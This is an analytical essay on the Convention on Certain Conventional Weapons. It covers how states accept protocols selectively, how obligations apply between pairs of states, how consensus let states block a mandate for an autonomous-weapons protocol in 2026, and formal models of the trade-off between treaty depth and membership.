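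How parties responded to new protocols is the best evidence for the first reading. By the dates in the UN's lists, 53 of today's parties had joined before Protocol IV was adopted in October 1995, and all but Laos have since accepted it. Of the 57 that had joined before the amended mine rules were adopted in May 1996, 51 have accepted them. Of the 93 that had joined before Protocol V, 73 have accepted it. Cuba took 17 years to accept Protocol IV and Benin took almost 24, while the United Kingdom took 20 years to accept Protocol V.

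The record of the 16 states that accepted protocols on only two subjects when they joined also tends to support this reading. Eleven of them have since accepted protocols on at least one more subject, and Benin, France, Gabon and the United States now cover all five. Benin had accepted only Protocols I and III for its first thirty years in the Convention, then accepted the amended mine rules, Protocol IV and Protocol V on one day in September 2019.

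Accepting a new protocol differs from accepting one that a state has already turned down. The table below covers only states that could have accepted a protocol when they joined the Convention but did not. For Protocols IV and V, it includes only states that joined after the parties had adopted the protocol.

| Protocol | Left it out on joining | Accepted it later |
|---|---|---|
| I | 7 | 0 |
| II (either version) | 12 | 3 |
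| III | 13 | 2 |
| IV | 26 | 10 |
| V | 16 | 7 |

States have later accepted fewer than a third of the protocols they left out when they joined the Convention. Later acceptance has been most common for Protocols IV and V. The three states that later accepted the mine rules were Jordan in 2000, Gabon in 2010 and Benin in 2019. Only France and the United States later accepted Protocol III, and no state has done so since January 2009. Of the eleven states that still haven't accepted it, eight joined the Convention in 2010 or earlier, so they have already had longer to accept it than France or the United States took.

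The burden of complying cannot alone explain this pattern, since states that first left out Protocol I, which restricts armies very little, were the least likely to accept the missing protocol later. The seven states that left it out are mostly small or poor countries with few officials available to work on weapons treaties, and most states outside Protocol III are similar. These omissions look more like neglect than evasion. Reminders and help with the paperwork might lead many of these states to accept the protocols, though this would not change how any army behaves.

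A few states have returned to accept more protocols and left out the same one again. In 2000, Israel accepted two protocols but not the one on incendiary weapons. South Korea joined in 2001 with Protocol I and the amended mine rules, and added Protocol V in January 2008 but still not Protocol III. Cuba accepted Protocols IV and V in November 2012 but kept to the 1980 mine rules. These governments were already reviewing their commitments and had officials able to complete the paperwork. The more convincing explanation in their case is that optional acceptance gave them a lasting way to avoid the more burdensome rules.

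The United States first accepted protocols on two subjects and later on five, which suggests growing commitment. But by its government's account, its later acceptance of Protocol III required no change in how it would fight. The government had told the Senate in 1997 that the protocol, with the reservation attached, was consistent with what American forces already did.

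## What binds two states that chose differently

Two states at war are bound toward each other only by the protocols that both have accepted. If only one has accepted the rules on incendiary weapons, those rules do not apply between them, whatever either has promised to other states. This follows from Article 7 of the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The article also covers wars among several states and gives outsiders a way to bring a protocol into effect.

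### How Article 7 works

Older treaties on the law of war had a cruder rule for mixed membership. Under Article 2 of the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), the rules applied only between states that had joined, and "then only if all the belligerents are parties". If one non-member entered a war, the treaty could cease to bind every state fighting in it. As the legal scholar Toman notes, the Geneva Convention of the day, which protected wounded soldiers, could not in strict law apply anywhere in the First World War, because Montenegro, a belligerent, had not joined it.

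Article 7(1) of the 1980 Convention abandons this approach. If one state in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have must still observe it towards one another. Suppose A and B are allies fighting C, and A and C have accepted Protocol III but B has not. The 1907 clause would have cancelled the protocol for all three. Under Article 7(1), C may not drop incendiary bombs on a military target among civilians in one of A's cities. The protocol does not stop C from making the same attack on one of B's cities, or B from making it on one of C's. C's army would have to check whose civilians lived around each target, and might well find it simpler to follow the protocol everywhere.

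Under Article 7(2), a state not bound by a protocol can bring it into effect for a particular war by accepting it, applying it in practice and notifying the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary. The states already bound by the protocol must then observe it towards that state, and Article 7(3) requires the depositary to inform the parties concerned immediately. Article 7(2) sets no waiting period, whereas ordinary acceptance takes effect after six months. A state outside the Convention also seems able to accept a single protocol this way, because the two-protocol minimum in Article 4 applies only to states that join the Convention.

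This gives a state that fears incendiary attack a reason to give up such attacks itself. The Lieber Institute's *Common Article 2 and Non-State Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict* similarly argues that a comparable clause in the 1949 Geneva Conventions would give armed groups a strong incentive to obey the law of war if it covered civil wars. Under Article 7(2), though, the bombs may fall before the notice arrives. Toman writes that under other treaties of this kind, a member at war with an outsider is expected to comply at first while it waits for the outsider's declaration. No state appears to have used Article 7(2), so that expectation is untested here.

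Article 7(4) gives a comparable option to movements fighting a party for self-determination. Israel, Singapore and Türkiye have declared that this provision has no effect for them, and the United States excluded the part that would have applied to it.

### Mexico and South Korea

Mexico and South Korea are very unlikely to fight each other, but the protocols they accepted show how little two parties can have in common. The table follows UNODA's entries for both states.

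| Text | Mexico | South Korea | Applies between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I (non-detectable fragments) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original Protocol II (mines) | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Amended Protocol II (mines) | No | Yes | No |
| Protocol III (incendiary weapons) | Yes | No | No |
| Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | Yes | No | No |
| Protocol V (explosive remnants of war) | No | Yes | No |

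Each of the six texts binds at least one of the two governments, but only one binds both, and it bans a weapon that probably never existed. Both versions of Protocol II forbid aiming mines at civilians or using them indiscriminately. Each government has accepted a different version, so both have made that promise, but to different groups of states.

The general law of treaties may close this gap. Under Article 40(5) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1980), a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has entered into force becomes a party to the amended treaty, unless it expresses a different intention. It also counts as a party to the unamended treaty in relation to any state that has not accepted the amendment.

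The dates are consistent with applying Article 40(5). The Vienna Convention entered into force in January 1980, more than eight months before negotiators in Geneva adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Mexico and South Korea were already parties to it. South Korea joined the amended mine rules in May 2001, after they took effect in December 1998. If Article 40(5) applies, the 1980 mine rules bind South Korea and Mexico in their relations with each other, although South Korea never accepted those rules by name.

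The main objection is that Article 40 does not apply when a treaty provides otherwise, as the 1980 Convention arguably does. Consent to each protocol is optional under the Convention, and amendments enter into force in the same way as the protocols, so a state seems to be bound by each version only if it gives notice of its consent to that version.

The meaning of "the treaty" is also unclear here. If it means Protocol II alone, Article 40(5) works as described. But a protocol is an integral part of the Convention for each state that accepts it, so "the treaty" could mean the whole Convention. South Korea would then count as a party to the unamended Convention in its relations with Mexico. That would not help Mexico, because the unamended Convention also left Protocol II optional.

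The argument that South Korea expressed a different intention by naming only the amended version is less convincing, because a state that joins after an amendment will normally name the newer text. If that were enough to exclude the older text, the second half of Article 40(5) would hardly ever apply.

Official practice provides some evidence against Mexico's position but does not settle the point. The UN's status table, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, does not list South Korea under the original Protocol II, but it lists states that gave notice of consent and has no column for a state that counts as a party only in relation to certain others. The ICRC's kit contains no warning that governments accepting only the amended version might also take on the older rules.

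Article 40(5) probably does not bind the two states to the original rules, because a treaty that requires express consent to each text leaves little room for implied consent. In practice, Mexico and South Korea would mainly lose technical duties, such as recording where they have laid planned minefields. Customary law already forbids both states to aim mines at civilians, and the 1997 ban, which Mexico joined, forbids it to lay anti-personnel mines in any circumstances. In a war, either government could also settle which rules apply by accepting the other's version under Article 7(2).

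### How many pairs of states a protocol covers

Because a protocol operates between pairs of states, the number of its parties overstates its reach. A better measure is the share of all pairs of parties to the Convention in which both states have accepted the protocol. If *n* of the Convention's *N* parties have accepted it, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, a share of *n*(*n* − 1)/[*N*(*N* − 1)].

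Of the Convention's 128 parties, 99 (77 per cent) have accepted Protocol V. Both states have accepted it in 4,851 of the 8,128 possible pairs, or 60 per cent.

| Text | Share of parties | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I | 95% | 89% |
| Original Protocol II | 75% | 56% |
| Amended Protocol II | 84% | 70% |
| Protocol III | 91% | 83% |
| Protocol IV | 87% | 75% |
| Protocol V | 77% | 60% |

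The share of pairs of states bound by a protocol is roughly the square of the share of the Convention's parties that have accepted it. When few states are missing, the percentage of missing pairs is therefore about twice the percentage of missing states. Protocol I, for example, lacks 5 per cent of the parties and 11 per cent of the pairs. Each new acceptance also adds more pairs than the one before. The tenth state to accept Protocol V added nine pairs, and the hundredth would add 99.

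These figures leave out states that never joined the Convention. Among all 195 UN member and observer states, Protocol V binds both states in only 26 per cent of pairs, and Protocol I in only 38 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that the formula gives every pair the same weight. Monaco and Nauru count for as much as India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars. Some dangerous pairs are well covered. India and Pakistan have both accepted rules on all five subjects, and so have Russia and Ukraine. But South Korea's choice of protocols would make no difference in a war with North Korea, which is outside the Convention, unless the North gave notice under Article 7(2). The same is true of Israel's choice in a war with Iran. Ethiopia and Eritrea, which fought each other from 1998 to 2000, are both still outside the Convention.

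Ideally, one would weight each pair by its chance of going to war and the weapons it might use, but nobody can estimate those chances with much confidence. Without such weights, a protocol's score could rise sharply because dozens of small states joined, even if their joining had no effect on the wars people expect. A protocol could also cover few pairs and still be valuable if rivals likely to fight each other had joined.

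A few of the pairs that the formula counts are only nominally covered. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces a note in which Canada denies that the Convention has any effect on its treaty relations with Palestine, yet the formula counts the two as a covered pair for any protocol that both have accepted. The formula also leaves out civil wars, in which a state faces an armed group and no second state's acceptance matters.

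### Layers added by amendments and reservations

Since states accept amendments separately, each amendment creates new differences between them. For mines, the 128 parties fall into four groups: 84 have accepted both versions of Protocol II, 23 only the amended one, 12 only the original and nine neither. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, if two states share only one version, that version governs their relations. If they share both, the older rules apply only so far as they are compatible with the newer ones. These rules give the following results for the 8,128 pairs of states.

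| Mine rules between the two states | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | 5,671 | 70% |
| Original Protocol II only | 1,074 | 13% |
| None in common, though each has accepted a version | 276 | 3% |
| None, because at least one has accepted neither version | 1,107 | 14% |

Mexico and South Korea are one of 276 pairs in which both states have accepted a version of the mine rules, but not the same one. Even if Article 40(5) applied to all of them, the share of pairs covered by some mine rules would rise only from 83 to 86 per cent. The 1,074 pairs bound only by the original rules are a larger problem. France, for example, has accepted the amended version, but in a war with Mexico the Convention would bind it only to the weaker rules of 1980.

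The 1907 convention on land warfare raised a similar difficulty because it replaced an 1899 convention that some states might prefer to keep. Under its Article 4, the 1907 convention replaced the earlier one between states that ratified it, and the 1899 convention stayed in force between its signatories that did not. A state that had joined only the 1907 convention and one that had joined only the 1899 convention would still have had neither in common. Mexico and South Korea are in this position with the protocols on mines.

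The 2001 amendment extended the Convention and its protocols to civil wars. Twenty states had accepted it by November 2003, so it entered into force in May 2004. (The list in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2001) has twenty-one entries, but one is a British company, AEA Technology, presumably included by mistake.) The amendment matters mainly for Protocols I, III and IV, because Amended Protocol II and Protocol V cover civil wars without it.

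A state can therefore accept Protocol III and still have no duty under it when it fights rebels at home. In March 2025 UNODA's table showed Pakistan, the Philippines and Mali in that position, all of which have fought long wars against insurgents. Israel had not accepted the amendment either, but it had declared when it joined that it would apply its chosen protocols to internal conflicts. Mexico and South Korea accepted the amendment in 2003, so each must observe Protocol I in a civil war, and Mexico must also observe Protocols III and IV. Where the amendment applies, it binds the armed group as well as the government, and Article 1(6) provides that this does not change the group's legal status.

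Reservations can divide the parties to a single protocol in much the same way. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention, if a state objects to a reservation but still accepts treaty relations, the reserved provisions do not apply between the two states to the extent of the reservation. Germany objected to the American reservation to Protocol III and Japan did not, yet the protocol gives them roughly the same protection against American incendiary attacks. Both can also rely on the same exception against the United States. Finland tried to avoid this result by declaring the reservation "without legal effect" between the two countries, which implies that the United States must observe the whole protocol towards Finland. International lawyers disagree about whether an objection can have that effect.

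### Customary law and common rules for joint forces

Customary law limits the effect of these gaps, because it binds states regardless of which protocols they accept. The Convention's preamble keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom in cases that no treaty covers, and Article 38 of the Vienna Convention confirms that a treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty once the rule has become customary. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg relied on this idea when defence lawyers argued that the 1907 land warfare convention did not apply because some belligerents had never joined it. The judges replied that by 1939 its rules bound everyone as custom, so they did not need to decide whether the treaty applied.

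*Customary International Humanitarian Law*, which Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck prepared for the ICRC in 2005, is the most detailed attempt to identify such rules. It includes rules on most of the weapons the protocols cover.

| Subject | Customary rule according to the study | Compared with the protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Non-detectable fragments | Banned | Same as Protocol I |
| Booby-traps | Banned on objects or people with special protection, and on objects likely to attract civilians | Less detailed than Protocol II |
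| Landmines | Armies must take particular care, record positions as far as possible, and clear the mines afterwards or help others do so | No requirements on detectability or self-destruction |
| Incendiary weapons | Armies must take particular care to spare civilians, and may not use them against soldiers if a less harmful weapon is feasible | No absolute ban on air attacks among civilians, but some protection for soldiers |
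| Blinding lasers | Banned | No ban on transfers |
| Unexploded shells and bombs | No specific rule | Lacks Protocol V's duties |

If the study is right, Mexico and South Korea are bound by considerably more rules toward each other than the first table shows, including a ban on blinding lasers. Customary law adds least on unexploded shells, where Protocol V also leaves 40 per cent of pairs uncovered. The technical rules that make Amended Protocol II stricter than the original also have no customary equivalent. A state that declines a protocol therefore tends to avoid its most specific duties, which are often those that would require an army to buy different equipment or clear ground.

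Not all governments accept the study's findings. When the United States signed the Convention in 1982, it declared that the protocols contained "new contractual rules", apart from provisions restating existing law, and that the new rules would bind only states that consented to them. In 2006 Bellinger and Haynes, the chief lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments, argued that the study relied too much on military manuals and other written statements and too little on what armies do in combat, especially the armies with most experience of war. The rule on using incendiary weapons against soldiers is among the easier ones to challenge, since Protocol III protects only civilians. Wide acceptance of a protocol is also ambiguous evidence of custom. States may accept a protocol because they regard the rule as binding on everyone, or because they think no such rule exists without a treaty.

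Neither Ethiopia nor Eritrea was a party to the Convention when they fought each other. The two governments set up the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission to arbitrate their claims. Its *Partial Award* on Ethiopia's western and eastern fronts deals with the planting of landmines alongside indiscriminate shelling. In a 2004 award on the central front, the commission had held that the mine treaties were too recent, and state practice too varied, for any of them to count as a whole as customary law. It accepted that parts of the 1980 mine protocol did, including the ban on indiscriminate use and the rules on recording minefields. Those parts therefore bound both states, although neither had accepted the protocol.

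States that fight side by side can narrow the gaps further by adopting common rules. The United Nations (1999) did this for its own forces, whose troops come from countries that have accepted different protocols. *Observance by United Nations forces of international humanitarian law*, a UN bulletin, forbids them to use non-detectable fragments, anti-personnel mines, booby-traps and incendiary weapons. These bans go further than Protocols II and III, which permit some uses of the last three. They apply equally to South Korean and Mexican contingents, and each contingent must also obey its own country's laws.

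The bulletin covers only forces under UN command and control. In coalitions led by NATO or by a single state, even with UN authorisation, each government normally keeps its own treaty obligations. Commanders then have to give each country's forces tasks that its obligations allow, or hold the whole force to the strictest member's rules.

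## Why a state that need not join can still block a new protocol

Before any state can accept or decline a protocol, states meeting at a conference have to adopt its text, which means agreeing on the wording and opening it for acceptance. Adoption binds no state, because each decides later whether to accept the protocol. But in practice a single objection at the adoption stage can stop a protocol, even for the states that want it.

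### Adoption under Article 8

Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party may propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The depositary asks the other parties whether they want a conference, and must call one if a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees. All states, including those outside the Convention, may participate fully. Parties can also consider new protocols at review conferences, which examine how the treaty is working. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that the first review conference suggested meeting every five years. The parties have roughly kept to that schedule.

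Only the parties to an existing protocol can adopt amendments to it, so a state that declined the protocol on mines has no say over changes to it. That state still has a say over a protocol on any new weapon, even though it could decline to join that one too.

Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". It does not mention consensus, but the 1980 conference made its decisions by general agreement. The general law of treaties is more permissive. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, a conference can adopt a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Supporters of a new protocol would probably fail if they argued that "the same manner" means only adoption at a conference, by whatever vote the conference allows. A treaty's meaning depends partly on how its parties apply it,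 and the parties to this one have worked by consensus for more than four decades.

Consensus also governs procedure. On 12 and 13 November 2026, the annual meetings on Protocol V and Amended Protocol II ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would agree to proceed only if observer organisations spoke at the end of the day and avoided politics. Russia objected mainly to the European Union, which has often used its observer speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Many international bodies would have settled the matter by a vote. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus under the Convention has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

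### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Three days later the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva, and its main business was to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had worked on the subject since the Fifth Review Conference set the group up in 2016. From 2021 the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). From 2023 it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

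The group adopted those elements on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Under the elements, armies should use such weapons within a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The elements contain no new bans. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, but still wanted the elements to be the basis for negotiating a protocol.

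Many governments agreed, although the available counts measure different things. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) put the number above 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the Convention among them. Those 66 are just over half of the Convention's 128 parties, so in principle they could have required the depositary to call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8, but they could not have made that conference adopt one.

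The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, produced a larger figure on 29 October 2026, when it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. At least 35 of the 163 must have been outside the Convention, and the resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count that, as Jurist describes it, includes states merely open to negotiating such an instrument.

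Governments had put forward three main plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029.

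On the opening day, Russia blocked the agenda in another dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegations discussed Schialer's plan anyway, and much of the bargaining took place in private. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the wording changed.

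| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" (all still disputed) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol, then on an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
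| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States for gradually weakening the text. Løvold attributes the last two deletions, of "negotiate" and of "prohibitions and restrictions", to Russia alone, and only on the basis of reports from the room. The American role in those final hours is less clear, but the United States had already argued openly for the non-binding outcome that the deletions left possible.

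*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, summarises the final document. The expert group will meet for ten days a year and report to the parties in 2028. It must examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether that law needs developing, then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group must agree on its report by consensus.

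The change of verb probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Losing the words "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because without them the group could complete its work by producing only voluntary guidance. The mandate still goes somewhat further than the 2023 one, since the group must now draft an instrument rather than just its elements.

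### Why not simply stay out?

Neither Russia nor the United States would have had to accept the protocol, but both have argued that new law is unnecessary. At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. According to 日本時事新聞, the American working paper argued that a non-binding text would be easier to update and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

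These reasons explain why a government might decline a protocol, but they explain why it would stop other governments from accepting one only if it expects to be affected anyway. That could happen in several ways.

One reason a state might block a protocol is that customary law could extend the protocol's rules to states that never joined it. The concern is plausible, since the ICRC's study listed the ban on blinding lasers as customary only ten years after states adopted Protocol IV, and the United States tried to guard against such an extension when it signed the Convention. But a state can usually avoid being bound by a customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming, which takes less effort than blocking a treaty that most governments want.

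A protocol might also stigmatize a weapon. Governments that declined to join would appear on a public list of states outside it, and might have to explain themselves whenever the weapon killed civilians. This would matter most to a state already using such weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A non-binding text adopted by consensus would be easier to accept in this respect, because it has no list of parties to show which governments stayed out.

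States that wanted stricter rules once blocked a protocol for a related reason. In November 2011 the United States backed a draft protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some fifty governments objected. Many of them had joined a 2008 treaty, made outside the Convention, that bans these weapons. None of them would have had to accept the new protocol either, but they feared that a weaker agreement would make the cluster munitions it still permitted look acceptable.

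A new protocol could also complicate operations with allies, mainly for the United States, though this seems more an inconvenience than a reason for a veto. Belgium, a NATO member, was among the seven states asking for a protocol. If it accepted one, American commanders would have to plan around what the protocol barred Belgian forces from doing. NATO has managed a similar split over anti-personnel mines since the 1997 ban, which most of its members joined and the United States did not.

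Finally, a state may want influence over a text it might later join. This explains the American position fairly well, since the United States offered its own plan and has so far accepted a protocol on every subject, though sometimes years late. Russia's conduct is much harder to explain this way, because under consensus it could have taken part in negotiations, shaped the draft and still blocked it at the end. Its refusal even to begin makes more sense if it expected a finished draft to be harder to block than an unwritten one. The refusal may also have a simpler explanation, since the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

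Russia's statements on autonomous weapons in October 2025 and September 2026 do not mention custom, stigma or allies, and 日本時事新聞 reports no such argument from the American paper, so the motives have to be inferred. The best clue is Russia's concern about where the talks take place. Vorontsov (2025), a foreign ministry official, told the General Assembly's committee in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* that moving the subject to another forum would be "counterproductive", and Russia repeated this at the September meeting. A government that cared only about its own obligations would have little reason to object, since it could just as easily decline a treaty made elsewhere. Russia evidently also cares what rules other states adopt for themselves, and it can block those rules within the Convention.

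### Whether consensus is worth its price

The usual defence of consensus is that rules made without the main military powers would not bind them. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan took this view in a 2024 submission to the UN, arguing that rules on autonomous weapons can work only if all the states concerned agree to them, including those with the most advanced technology. Vorontsov likewise praised the expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defence interests". The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the November decision a significant step forward and said that consensus had ruled out a mandate for a treaty.

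The Convention's record gives this defence some support. States negotiated every protocol by consensus, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have now accepted rules on every subject the protocols cover. Governments are probably more willing to join a protocol they helped write and could have blocked.

日本時事新聞 also argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. This overstates the danger, because under Article 7 the protocol would not bind Japan in a conflict with any of them, although Japan might find it impractical to equip and train its forces for two sets of rules.

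The defence also assumes that states will accept a text adopted by consensus, but the Convention does not guarantee this. The United States did not block Protocol III in 1980, but it did not accept the protocol until 2009. A reluctant state can therefore use its veto over adoption to have a text weakened to suit it, then decline to accept the result. Every party has this power, including one that has accepted only two protocols.

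Critics argue that consensus produces only what the least willing government will tolerate, or nothing. States adopted the last new protocol in 2003. Belgium warned in October 2026 that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the Convention's ability to deal with current threats, and after the conference the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The criticism is strongest where acceptance is optional. A member has a fair claim to approve the terms of a treaty that will bind it, but that claim is much weaker when the member can stay out.

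Optional acceptance seems to make some governments more willing to let a protocol pass. Twenty states that were parties to the Convention in 2003 have stayed out of Protocol V, and none of them blocked its adoption, though some may have meant to join it. But optional acceptance cannot help when a state objects to the protocol existing at all, not just to being bound by it. Supporters can make a protocol as strict as they like only if they can adopt it without the reluctant states. Under consensus, they have to satisfy those states first. On autonomous weapons, they gave up most of what they had asked for without getting a promise from either Russia or the United States to join anything.

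If the expert group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, the parties will have to agree to pursue it and then to adopt a text. Russia and the United States can object at each step, and neither would have to decide whether to accept the protocol until the text has been adopted.

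## Do treaties trade depth for members? Models and statistics

In the talks on autonomous weapons, states that were free to decline a protocol still got its terms softened. Theorists of international cooperation have long expected similar weakening in any agreement that tries to include everyone. In a passage from 1996 that Bernauer and colleagues quote, Downs and colleagues describe how Mediterranean states reached consensus on a pollution control plan by removing every meaningful limit on dumping and leaving out enforcement, after which pollution increased.

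### One standard for every member

An invented example shows why this might happen. Five states each hold 1,000 old landmines, and they negotiate a treaty under which every member must destroy the same share. State A would destroy at most 50 per cent, B 45, C 35, D 30 and E 5. A state that finds the share too high stays out and destroys nothing, so the required share can be no higher than the least willing member will accept.

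| Members | Common share | Mines destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 900 |
| A, B and C | 35% | 1,050 |
| A, B, C and D | 30% | 1,200 |
| All five | 5% | 250 |

Admitting E cuts the number of mines destroyed by almost four fifths. But admitting D was worthwhile, because it weakened the rule only slightly and applied it to one more state's mines. So adding a member can make a treaty more useful even when it makes the treaty shallower.

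Downs and colleagues built a formal model of this kind in 1998. As Gilligan describes it, eleven states differ in how strict a policy they want, and the members vote on a single policy for the whole group. Under simple majority voting, the group adopts the policy its middle member prefers. If all eleven states join, the middle member is the one that wants the sixth strictest policy, but if only the five strictest join, it is the one that wants the third strictest. Downs and colleagues concluded that agreements that start small and admit others later will tend to become deeper than those that start large.

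Gilligan points out that voting suits a parliament better than a treaty, because a state that loses the vote can refuse to sign. Oddly, the two keenest states in the model's five-member treaty could pollute more than they did before and still comply.

### Letting members do different amounts

If each of the five states could destroy the share it was willing to, they would destroy 1,650 mines in total, and E's membership would not reduce the number the others destroyed. This is the intuition behind Gilligan's argument that the trade-off comes from requiring the same policy of every member. Each state's limit is fixed in this example, but a state will usually do more if others do more in return. In Gilligan's model, states can bargain over how much each will do.

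Each state in the model chooses a level for some harmful activity, such as polluting a shared sea. State *i* has a preferred level *z*ᵢ for itself, but wants everyone else's level to be zero. If its actual level is *x*ᵢ, its welfare is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the other states. A state therefore loses by moving away from its own preferred level and loses again from whatever the others do, and because the terms are squared, large polluters do disproportionate harm. With no treaty, every state sets its preferred level, and all of them could gain from a deal.

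Bargaining starts when a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, naming the members it wants and setting a level for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, a proposer is again chosen at random and bargaining repeats, though the states value later agreement slightly less. Once a treaty is in force, members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old levels. The proposer offers each state just enough to make it sign, or more if the state would otherwise cheat.

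Gilligan works through a case with five states. The first four would each choose a level of 1 for themselves, and the fifth, the heaviest polluter, would choose 2. State 1 proposes the treaty. The table compares a treaty that includes all five states with one that leaves out the fifth.

| | No treaty | Treaty without State 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
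| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the reluctant state makes the treaty deeper for States 2, 3 and 4, which cut to 0.11 instead of 0.33. They accept this because they gain more from State 5's cut, from 2 to 1.34, than they lose by cutting further themselves. Only State 1 cuts slightly less, which it can do because it makes the proposal. Gilligan proves that adding a member never raises the level of any state other than the proposer.

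If the model instead requires one common level, that level is a weighted average of what all the members want. It is then easy to find cases in which no treaty can include everyone, and the trade-off between depth and membership returns.

State 5 joins in the model because the treaty is assumed to fail if any state refuses. Gilligan admits that this is a limitation, because real treaties normally enter into force without every relevant state. If the others went ahead without it, State 5 would be better off outside, polluting as before while they cut back. The Convention lets a state stay out of a protocol while others join, since a protocol needs only twenty acceptances to enter into force.

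The punishment in the model also fits weapons treaties poorly. Members of a pollution treaty might stop cutting emissions if one of them cheated, but Denmark is unlikely to start dropping incendiary bombs among civilians because another party had done so in a war elsewhere.

### Whether choosing protocols is enough

States can take on more or fewer obligations under the Convention, but only by accepting or declining each protocol as a whole. Each protocol normally sets one standard for all the states that accept it. The Convention as a whole therefore meets Gilligan's condition, but mostly fails it for each weapon.

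In the landmine example, suppose a protocol required members to destroy 30 per cent of their mines. E could join the general treaty but decline the protocol, so the other four would destroy 1,200 mines and E none. That is far more than the 250 destroyed under a rule that suited everyone, but less than 1,650, partly because A, B and C have no duty to exceed 30 per cent and partly because E does nothing. In Gilligan's model, the reluctant state's modest contribution persuades the others to do more, and a state that declines a protocol makes no such contribution.

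Several protocols of different strictness on the same weapon would come closer. With one protocol at 5 per cent, another at 30 and a third at 45, the five states would destroy 1,550 mines. The Convention's two versions of its mine rules are somewhat similar, and twelve parties have accepted only the weaker one. The danger is that a state that would have accepted the stricter rules if there were no alternative accepts the weaker ones instead and still counts as having joined.

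States can also adjust the standard within a protocol. Those that used the nine-year deferral in Amended Protocol II accepted the same final standard as the other parties, but later. The American reservation to Protocol III is closer to a standard specific to one state, but the United States set that standard itself, whereas in Gilligan's model the other members have to agree to it.

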